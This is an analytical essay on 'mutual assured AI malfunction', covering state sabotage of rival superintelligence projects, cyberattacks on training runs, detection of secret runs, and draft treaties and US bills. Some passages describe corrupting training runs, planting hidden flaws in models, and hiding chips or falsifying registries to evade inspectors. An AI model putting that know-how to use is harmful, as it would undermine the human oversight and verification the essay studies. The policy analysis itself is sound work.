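The argument that easier sabotage restrains rival AI projects starts with two fears. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons so quickly that nuclear arsenals would no longer protect its rivals, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome would harm other states, so they have reason to disable the project early, and a state that expects this has less reason to start.

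The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. A lead of a few months could then grow very large.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, a state does not launch its missiles because the other side would launch in return, whereas under MAIM the attack comes while the AI project is still unfinished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

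A state would start with mild measures and escalate if the rival carried on.

| Step | Example | If hacking became very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading researchers' messages to see how far they have got | Spies would depend on informants and satellites |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly corrupting a training run | Only an insider could do it |
| Overt cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or power | The attack would usually fail |
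| Physical strike | Firing missiles at the data centre | Still possible |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI | Still possible |

Several measures are meant to keep this standoff stable. States would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and allow enough inspection to show that an ordinary chatbot service is not a bid for dominance. They would also avoid hardening their sites in ways a rival might read as preparation for such a bid.

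Unlike most ways of governing AI, MAIM works better when computers are insecure. If defenders could stop most hackers, states would lose cyberattacks as an option short of physical force. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes. A government that misjudged what a building contained might fire on a nuclear-armed rival.

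Strong cyber offense keeps the milder options for sabotage open, but sabotage takes more than gaining access. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra only had to recover an administrator's password. A saboteur with that password would still need to know what to change and how to do enough damage before the developers noticed.

### Could a rival see the danger in time?

Deterrence requires a threshold that the other side can recognise and spies can monitor. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually. If AI systems did 60% of a laboratory's research one year, 75% the next and 90% the year after, it would be hard to say when recursive self-improvement began. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think its early stages are arguably already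 visible in the work coding agents do for AI developers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a state that waits to sabotage a rival's project until automated AI researchers are at work leaves itself almost no margin for error. An earlier threshold is also hard to define, because a model trained to be good at ordinary programming will probably be good at AI research too.

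Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an intelligence recursion would happen inside a closed building, where rivals might not notice it, whereas everyone would notice if the power grid went down.

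In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies would reliably notice a rival's progress toward superintelligence. He argues that governments watch chips, computing power and data centres because these are easy to count, but a new algorithm or training method could matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 for this reason. Governments would have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough could happen before intelligence agencies reported it. The rival would also have a strong reason to feed them false information.

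MAIM's defenders answer that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach it, leaving time to act. But under MAIM, governments would attack based on what they can see, so mistakes matter more than they would under a policy of waiting.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a decisive lead. The government's spies will raise an alarm 80% of the time if the rival is close and 10% of the time if it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is close is about 30%.

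Whether 30% is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Let L be the loss from letting a real bid succeed, and K the cost of attacking an innocent project. If an attack would work, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real bid exceeds

K / (K + L).

With L = 100 and K = 200 for a missile strike that could start a war, the government needs to be 67% sure, so it should not strike. With K = 5 for a covert cyberattack, it needs to be only about 4.8% sure, so it would have attacked before the alarm went off. These figures are invented, but in general, as hacking gets cheaper and easier to hide, governments will be willing to sabotage on weaker evidence.

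Inspections would improve the evidence, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't make a convincing threat about activity it cannot yet observe. It prefers a much earlier threshold, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This threshold is better for deterrence because inspectors can count chips, although it would delay some of the benefits of AI.

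### How much delay does a cyberattack buy?

The best-known attempt to hold back a weapons programme by hacking is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built. It reached the control computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which had no internet connection. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds and hid its changes from the engineers.

In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. This is consistent with MIRI's claim that Stuxnet probably affected 11% of the centrifuges. But centrifuges of that type often broke anyway, so nobody outside Iran knows how many of the 1,000 the worm destroyed.

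The delay is even harder to measure. Officials in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years, according to the *New York Times*. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the evidence for a serious setback was weak, and Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. These assessments differ because nobody can observe how fast Iran would have progressed without the attack. A government that sabotaged an AI project would have the same problem and might not know whether it needed to attack again.

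If a cyberattack destroyed 11% of the chips used for a 90-day training run, the remaining chips would finish the run in about 101 days, a delay of only 11 days. MIRI doubts that a worm could do much more, because a large project may use several types of chip in buildings run by different organisations, and operators can cut the power once they notice an attack. Damage to the power supply could last longer, since large transformers often take more than a year to replace, but hackers have rarely done lasting harm to such equipment.

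Backups limit the damage further. Suppose a saboteur destroys a training cluster on day 60 of a run. If the developers saved a copy of the unfinished model that morning and kept it elsewhere, they lose less than a day of training, plus the time it takes to find other chips. A quieter attack could set them back further. If someone began corrupting the run on day 20 and nobody noticed until day 60, the developers would have to go back 40 days. MIRI thinks they would probably notice much sooner, because they track a model's performance closely as it trains.

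Sabotage could also make a finished model less useful. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China might plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The US military might then be afraid to rely on the model. Making such a claim would take very little effort, though it would lose its effect if China made it about every new model.

War games have produced similar results. *Refining MAIM* describes two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. The attacks slowed both sides, but even unrestricted hacking and missile strikes did not stop AI development in any game its author had seen. The sample is small, and the outcome of a game depends on how much damage its designers think an attack would do.

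How much delay is enough depends on the purpose. On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier. If that is roughly the gap between the United States and China, delaying the leader by six months would more than close it, and neither country would have superintelligence to itself. That delay would do little to stop both countries from building superintelligence six months later. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want a few years to negotiate something better, which would require a saboteur to succeed many times.

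Delaney estimates the chance of a meaningful delay at about 25%, by multiplying three probabilities. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that set the Americans back at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The estimate is one person's judgment, but it shows how a threat can look plausible at every stage and still probably fail.

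### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to abandon its AI project. The state would lose the project whether it gave up or was sabotaged, so it might as well try.

The earlier calculation of whether cheating pays shows when this objection holds, once it includes a reward for restraint. Let G be the gain from winning the race, c the loss if sabotage stops the project, r the reward for holding back, and m the chance that sabotage works. Racing does not pay if

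(1 − m)G − mc < r,

so m has to be greater than (G − r) / (G + c). The table assumes G = 100.

| Loss if sabotage works (c) | Reward for holding back (r) | Success rate that sabotage needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 95% |
| 50 | 0 | 67% |
| 5 | 30 | 67% |
| 50 | 30 | 47% |

Rehman and colleagues are considering the case in the first row, where a state whose bid fails loses little more than the money it spent. Sabotage then has to work almost every time to deter the state, and Stuxnet suggests that it is unlikely to be that reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and others would see from its refusal to negotiate that they needed stronger measures.

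Those stronger measures fall in the second row, where the victim loses more than its project. Threats to use them are also less credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the commentary's point that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

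According to Hendrycks and Khoja, ideas about what is acceptable will change as governments understand the stakes, and intelligence agencies already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. They also argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. These arguments are good for covert hacking, which needs little political courage, but much weaker for missiles. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), observes that attacks small enough to hide may also have limited effects. So the attacks a government would be most willing to carry out probably achieve the least, unless AI lets it launch so many that the damage adds up.

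In the third row, a reward of 30 lowers the threshold by the same amount as a much harsher penalty, without any risk of war. Mueller suggests technology exchanges or greater openness about AI projects as inducements. He thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well.

A state also has to believe that restraint is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with rough payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. A state that trusts its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing, and even a small chance of sabotage would make racing the worse choice. But a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, because it gets 1 instead of 0.

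Easy hacking makes this trust harder to establish. A state that has stopped at the agreed line will want its rival to leave its permitted projects alone. If the rival can keep damaging them in secret and pass the damage off as ordinary faults, the state gains nothing by stopping.

### Does strong offense reward whoever strikes first?

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states that want only to be safe often frighten each other because the steps one state takes to protect itself can make others less secure. The problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell preparations for defense from preparations for attack. Even a state that would rather not fight then has a reason to strike first, because it fears that its rival is about to attack.

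Sabotage between AI powers fits this description well if hacking is easy. An agency that breaks into a data centre only to check on a rival's progress needs much the same access as one that plans to corrupt the training run, so a victim that discovers the intrusion cannot tell which was intended. Arnold describes how each side might reason that the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and that it should therefore attack first.

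Hacking can also increase the pressure to attack early. An attacker can lose access to a network overnight if the defender fixes a flaw, so a government in a crisis may use its access for fear of losing it. And if AI agents do most of a country's hacking, the country also needs the data centres that run them to retaliate. A surprise attack on those data centres could therefore remove its ability to retaliate as well as delay its research.

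During the Cold War, submarines removed much of the temptation to strike first because an attacker could not find them all. A cyber equivalent might be cheap. By the rough estimate used earlier for stolen weights, 1,000 chips could run about 5,000 agents, so a country could keep a few small reserves in scattered buildings. But these would look like the hidden sites that inspectors are trying to find. An agreement might have to allow each side a reserve of a declared size, with inspectors checking the number of chips but not publishing their locations.

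Easy hacking could also make governments more cautious. James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, argues that a state whose systems might be compromised cannot be confident that any complicated military operation will work. If both sides have this doubt, starting a war becomes less attractive. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state may not know a rival has already broken in, and so may enter a confrontation overconfident. Fearon's argument therefore depends on leaders taking the possibility of a hidden intruder seriously. Widely publicised tests like AISI's may encourage them to do so.

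Fearon also doubts that the fear behind MAIM is justified. He expects that even very advanced AI could not guarantee the destruction of a well-hidden nuclear arsenal, so a country that fell behind could still deter an invasion. If leaders believed him, they would have much less reason to sabotage anyone. Mueller replies that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts, and that a government that wrongly expects to lose everything may attack anyway.

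Formal models mostly support the pessimists, given their assumptions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π,

where I is the cost of striking, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage if it doesn't. With I = 1, π = 0.1 and D = 100, the prize would have to be worth more than 910. If D doubles to 200, the figure rises to 1,810, so the horror of nuclear war discourages anyone from starting one.

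In the model's version of the AI race, D drops out because a state that waits is just as exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival as a state that races. Sabotage could help discourage racing again, but only if a state that waited could reliably stop one that raced.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but whatever one player does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. The result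 supports the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals will tend towards sabotage, but gives less support to the hope that they will settle into a stable balance.

### A project open to sabotage is open to thieves

MAIM conflicts with protecting model weights. Delaney points out that someone who favours MAIM should not want laboratories to reach SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states, because rivals could not then watch a project or disrupt it by hacking. They might have to use missiles instead.

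The flaws that let a rival state in will also let in others, such as a criminal group that could steal the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself treats keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists as one of its main aims. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that theft by a rival state is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. That may be true for the balance of power, but theft also puts the model on two countries' computers, and a third party can then steal it from whichever is easier to break into.

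Theft also makes sabotage less effective, because destroying a data centre does not destroy weights that have already been copied from it. Even without theft, the developer will have its own backups, and about 20 chips are enough to run a one-terabyte model. A saboteur can stop a training run that still needs tens of thousands of chips for several months, but once the run is over, the saboteur would have to find every copy of a file that fits on a single drive. If a thief stole an almost finished model shortly before another state destroyed the original project, the thief could take the lead.

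A laboratory could reduce this conflict by protecting the weights but leaving the supporting equipment exposed. It could, for example, keep the weights in a sealed enclave with a very slow link to the outside, and run the cooling plant and power supply on a separate network. A rival that hacked the cooling system could then stop the training without getting any closer to the weights. A criminal demanding a ransom could also stop the training, and the laboratory's owners would have to accept that risk. Mueller doubts that the United States could deliberately create such a vulnerability, because its AI industry is large, has many spare sites and belongs mostly to private companies.

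RAND researchers have instead proposed reducing what a rival could gain from sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI infrastructure resilient enough to withstand attacks. Mazarr's version adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so there would be no single moment when a rival had to act or be dominated.

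Resilience deals better with Jervis's problem, because a state that can survive a first strike has less reason to fear one. Much of it would work even if hackers could enter almost any network, since backups and spare equipment are useful even after a break-in. But resilience protects reckless projects as well as careful ones. If Mazarr is wrong and one country does pull far ahead, its rivals will have promised not to interfere, and its project will be harder to sabotage if they break that promise.

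### Enforcing an agreement, or driving projects into hiding

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could help states cooperate. States would be reluctant to accept limits on AI if nobody could stop a violator, and the ability to disable a forbidden project would help enforce an agreement. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a stable balance of this kind requires each side to see enough of what the other is doing and to be capable of sabotage.

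The threat of sabotage can undermine the first condition. A developer that expects an attack will want to conceal its chips, spread them out and mislead observers. Mazarr lists hiding and dispersal among his resilience measures, and Wildeford and Delaney mention deliberate secrecy as one way for the United States to resist MAIM. Each hidden site makes rivals less sure of what they face and therefore more likely to attack the sites they can see.

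An agreement could reverse this incentive by making declared sites safer than hidden ones. Members would promise not to attack any data centre that was open to inspection and within the limits, and would reserve sabotage for sites that a state had hidden or closed to inspectors. The promise would also have to cover covert hacking, and members that broke it would need to face a penalty.

Sabotage would be most useful against a state that expelled the inspectors and openly began a large training run. Other governments would already know where its big data centres were, so they would not have to act on uncertain evidence of a violation. Repeated attacks on power, cooling and software could prolong a three-month run and give diplomats more time. The state would know this beforehand, which might deter it from expelling the inspectors.

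The threat of sabotage would restrain a hidden project much less, because a state has to find a site before it can sabotage it, and small sites are hard to spot from outside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence can slow AI development temporarily but probably cannot stop it permanently, because better algorithms and distributed training will eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary. A government that relied on sabotage would then need much better intelligence to maintain the same threat.

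## Would these mechanisms together catch a secret large training run?

Two hypothetical violations show how hard it might be to find a secret project. In the "large run", a state trains a model from scratch with 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. In the "small run", it starts from stolen weights and adds 10²⁵ FLOP of training, also over six months. Suppose the state belongs to an agreement that forbids both, and that the other members have chip records, inspectors, monitoring devices, informants and spies.

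### How many chips would the runs need?

A chip delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in six months, so the large run takes about 158,000 chips and the small run about 1,600. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, the runs draw about 220 megawatts and 2 megawatts respectively.

These figures apply to Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The newer B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation when they estimated the cost of training on B200s.

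| Chip and method | Large run | Small run |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 158,000 chips, 220 MW | 1,600 chips, 2 MW |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 70,000 chips, 140 MW | 700 chips, 1.4 MW |
| B200, 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 28,000 chips, 56 MW | 280 chips, 0.6 MW |

The B200 rows assume two kilowatts per chip. A real project might need more chips than the last row suggests, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. Even in that row, the large run needs a big industrial site, while the small run would fit in a few shipping containers. The H100 figures used below therefore make secret runs look easier to detect than the B200 figures would.

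The large run is also no longer at the frontier if recent trends have continued. It would use twice the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a model from July 2025. At fivefold growth a year, the biggest runs would now be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### What would other states notice?

| Evidence | Who might notice, and when | Large run | Small run | What a successful hack could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
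| Chip records | Registry staff, at the next comparison with factory shipments | A large gap, if the chips were ever registered | A gap small enough to pass as an error | Registry entries, but not copies held elsewhere |
| Satellite images | Intelligence agencies, during construction | Large buildings and cooling equipment | An ordinary building | Images in one agency's archive |
| Visits to declared sites | Inspectors, on their next random visit | Many empty servers, if the chips came from there | A few empty servers | The surprise, if the host reads the inspectors' calendar |
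| Power and network monitors | The verifier, within a day or after several weeks | Nothing, unless the state uses declared chips | Nothing, unless the state uses declared chips | Alarms and stored readings |
| Insiders | Interviewers or foreign agencies, at any time | Hundreds of possible sources | Perhaps 50 possible sources | Informants' anonymity |

The large run's size makes it hard to hide. Its 158,000 chips would fill nearly 20,000 servers weighing about 2,600 tonnes. If the state divided them among 16 sites, each would draw about 14 megawatts, still above the 10 megawatts at which image-recognition software found every data centre in a small test. The state would need at least 23 sites to stay below that level, which would require more builders and power connections and slow the training. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a determined state might, with difficulty, hide up to 100,000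 chips.

The registry might miss the chips if the state had bought them before the agreement. Tracing could leave about a million old chips unaccounted for, and the large run needs only 16% as many. A state that took the chips from its declared data centres would be more likely to be caught. If it had declared a million chips, inspectors who opened 20 randomly chosen servers would have a 97% chance of finding at least one empty.

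It could instead leave the chips where they were and disguise the work. Monitors that compare declared work with chip time may have to tolerate a 20% discrepancy, because honest estimates of efficiency vary that much. Hiding 158,000 chips' worth of work within that margin would require falsifying the records of 790,000 monitored chips. Metering the whole site's power might also reveal, within a day, training hidden among declared inference.

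Leaks by insiders would add a modest chance of discovery. Roughly 3,000 person-years of work at Dimona, Israel's nuclear site, led to one public disclosure. At that rate, if 500 people worked on the large run for two years, including construction, the chance of at least one disclosure would be about 28%.

Other states would therefore probably discover the large run, perhaps before training started. The warning could still be short. xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, using an existing factory building. A hacker could delay discovery by altering the registry or one agency's satellite images, but could not remove the buildings from every country's images.

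The small run is much easier to hide. Its 200 servers weigh about 26 tonnes, which a few lorries could carry. The chips cost about $48 million and amount to 0.16% of the million that tracing might miss. If the state took the chips from a declared stock of a million, inspectors would have to open about 1,900 random servers for a 95% chance of finding an empty one. The state could also hide the work inside the 20% margin of a single site with 8,000 chips, if the site's declared work was also training. If 50 people knew about the project for six months, the chance of a disclosure would be less than 1% at the Dimona rate.

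The theft of a model may be the best clue, if the laboratory notices a terabyte leaving its network or gets a chance to test the stolen copy for hidden markers.

If the stolen model had 200 billion active parameters, 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to train it on about eight trillion more tokens, roughly 500 times as many as in the distillation example based on Claude's answers. A state could use this training to specialise the model in hacking or weapons design. On these figures, the small run would more likely than not stay secret until it finished.

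### Why three checks can fail like one

If three layers of verification each detect 60% of violations and fail independently, all three miss only 6.4%, so together they detect 94%. But suppose that 30% of the time a shared weakness disables all three. The combined detection rate is then

(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ],

where s is the chance of the shared failure, p is each layer's detection rate the rest of the time, and n is the number of layers. With s = 0.3, p = 0.6 and n = 3, the result is 66%.

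Adding more layers with the same weakness hardly helps. A fourth would raise the detection rate to 68%, and no number of them could raise it above 70%. A fourth layer that detects 60% of violations but does not share the weakness would raise the rate to 86%. Inspectors with money for one more check should therefore choose one that works differently, even if it is somewhat less accurate than a copy of an existing one.

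A single chip registry is probably the most dangerous weakness these mechanisms share. Inspectors would use it to choose which servers to open, work out how much power a site should draw, and estimate how many hidden chips to look for. If a hacker deleted 158,000 entries before the first inspection, all three checks could give falsely reassuring results. Chipmakers, buyers and rival governments should keep separate copies and compare them regularly.

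Separate copies of a chip registry do not help if they all repeat one company's mistake. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia's Jensen Huang on whether he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg. If he had not, every copy of a registry based on Nvidia's figures could contain the same error.

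A sensor supplier could cause a similar failure. If one company makes the power meters, cameras and network taps, a flaw in their common software could disable all of them on the same day. Using one AI model to read satellite images, compare interviews and inspect training data would carry the same risk. A breach of the inspectorate's own network could also cause such a failure, since the network could hold the visit schedule, the site plans and the names of informants.

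Some weaknesses that these mechanisms share have nothing to do with computers. For example, if every investigation needs the same council's consent, one member's veto can make all the evidence useless.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 combines more of these mechanisms than any other proposal here. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The large run exceeds that upper limit a thousandfold and the small run tenfold. The limit is low even by 2025 standards, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

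Members would track new chips, search for existing ones, and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues consider voluntary declarations insufficient because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant features inside the chips would do some of the inspectors' work, so owners could use the chips more freely with fewer inspections.

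Small groups of chips outside the monitored facilities leave a gap. At the assumed speed, 16 unmonitored H100s would pass the 10²² FLOP threshold in 18 days, although they would take five years to reach 10²⁴. A state could also divide the small run's 1,600 chips into 100 groups, each within the limit, and connect them over the internet. This would be awkward because each group would have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, barely enough to hold a one-terabyte model and too little to train all of it in the usual way. The groups would have to train a smaller model or change only some of the weights.

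The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the thresholds obsolete. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest forbidden research.

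Much of this would still work if hackers broke in. They cannot move chips out of a guarded building, and inspectors can still open servers and question researchers. The later stage, after the new chip features arrive, is more vulnerable because members would rely more on the chips' own reports and less on visits. An inspectorate that expects breaches should keep up the visits during that stage.

The draft is weakest against a stolen model that is already dangerous. Scher and colleagues designed it to stop anyone from training dangerous models, and they acknowledge that once such a model exists, governments would also have to control its use, with more intrusive monitoring. That concern is more pressing now than when they wrote, because a thief who stole a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could use it without any training.

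### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The main American arrangement is much looser. It is a voluntary accord that technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking other people's computers. Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the accord raised questions about enforcement.

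In early December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still called a "nonbinding accord". They are to hire the auditors by 31 December, and by the end of January write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review their compliance. But nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

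The accord relies on companies to choose their auditors and supply accurate records. An auditor might discover that a signatory had lost its weights or trained an undeclared model, but a hacker could mislead an honest auditor by altering the records. A thief could also get in through the auditor's laptop. The reported commitments don't limit training or include a count of chips, so they would not help anyone find a foreign government's secret run. Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in telling Senate leaders that audits had to be mandatory and independent, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

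Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government can limit how fast capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
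| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to expose a secret training run by an American company, because its evaluators would work on site and test models before the company used them internally. They could notice a new cluster even if the company's logs were false. MONITOR's licence applies at release, so it would be less useful against a model the company never planned to release. FRONTIER began in July as a bill about model cards (public descriptions of a model), audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and it still depends heavily on what developers disclose.

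A legal order to stop training would also survive a break-in better than a remote off-switch, as long as officials delivered it in person and checked that the chips were off. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. All three are still proposals, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. In September, senators said the AI bills then before them were not advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

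None of these bills would let China check what the American government was doing. They could still make a treaty easier to carry out, because officials already stationed in the companies would know where the chips were and how to recognise a large run. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could examine company data, question staff and look at the hardware would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for a known laboratory, but much less so for 1,600 chips in a building that inspectors don't know about.

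### What happens after detection?

Even if other states detect the run quickly, the violator may still gain something valuable. Suppose they discover it two months after training begins and take another two months to agree on a response. By then the violator has used about 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and it can keep the unfinished model. Enforcement would work much better if other states spotted the site by satellite during construction.

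Under the MIRI draft, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project. A separate process for settling disputes is meant to keep members from acting on a misunderstanding. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that abandoned the agreement could start training quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version because it preserves the useful work existing models do.

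Enforcement against the small run is harder, since the state had a working model before training began and will probably keep a copy whatever happens. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to be more than five times what the model is worth to the state to deter it. Few governments would impose a penalty that large on a major trading partner over 26 tonnes of equipment.

### Could governments abuse the monitoring?

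A system capable of finding 1,600 chips could also be used to find people. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to contribute to superintelligence, and the draft agreement would have governments interview them and gather intelligence on their work. A government could use a list of these researchers to harass critics or stop scientists from leaving the country. Officials who decide which training methods are acceptable could also favour one company over another.

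Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could serve authoritarian ends, but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company builds a superintelligence it can control, between one and ten people could hold unrivalled power. To limit abuse, they propose defining the monitors' authority narrowly, sharing control between countries and making the process more transparent. Preferring the agreement is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts that it is near would be accepting a definite loss of privacy to prevent an uncertain danger.

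Easy hacking makes these safeguards less reliable, because a government can steal files it is not allowed to see. Laws against misuse would not bind a foreign intelligence agency that broke into the inspectorate and copied the list of researchers. The inspectorate should therefore delete interview notes after a fixed period and keep lists of people separate from lists of chips.

Monitoring will also become more intrusive if algorithms keep improving, because inspectors would eventually have to look for powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. They use these concerns to justify restricting research, but they are also a reason to let an agreement lapse unless its members renew it.

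### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

The United States could not achieve much by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could help during an investigation, for example if one side needed to ask quickly whether the other was behind a suspicious break-in, but it would not let either side count the other's chips.

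When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for their countries to coordinate on AI security risks, while Trump opposed global regulation that might stifle the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action, but Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

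Bessent also insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft, which explicitly gives up that lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200s it was allowed to buy because it was developing its own chips. If that continues, a registry will increasingly depend on records from Chinese factories, which Beijing would have to open to inspectors.

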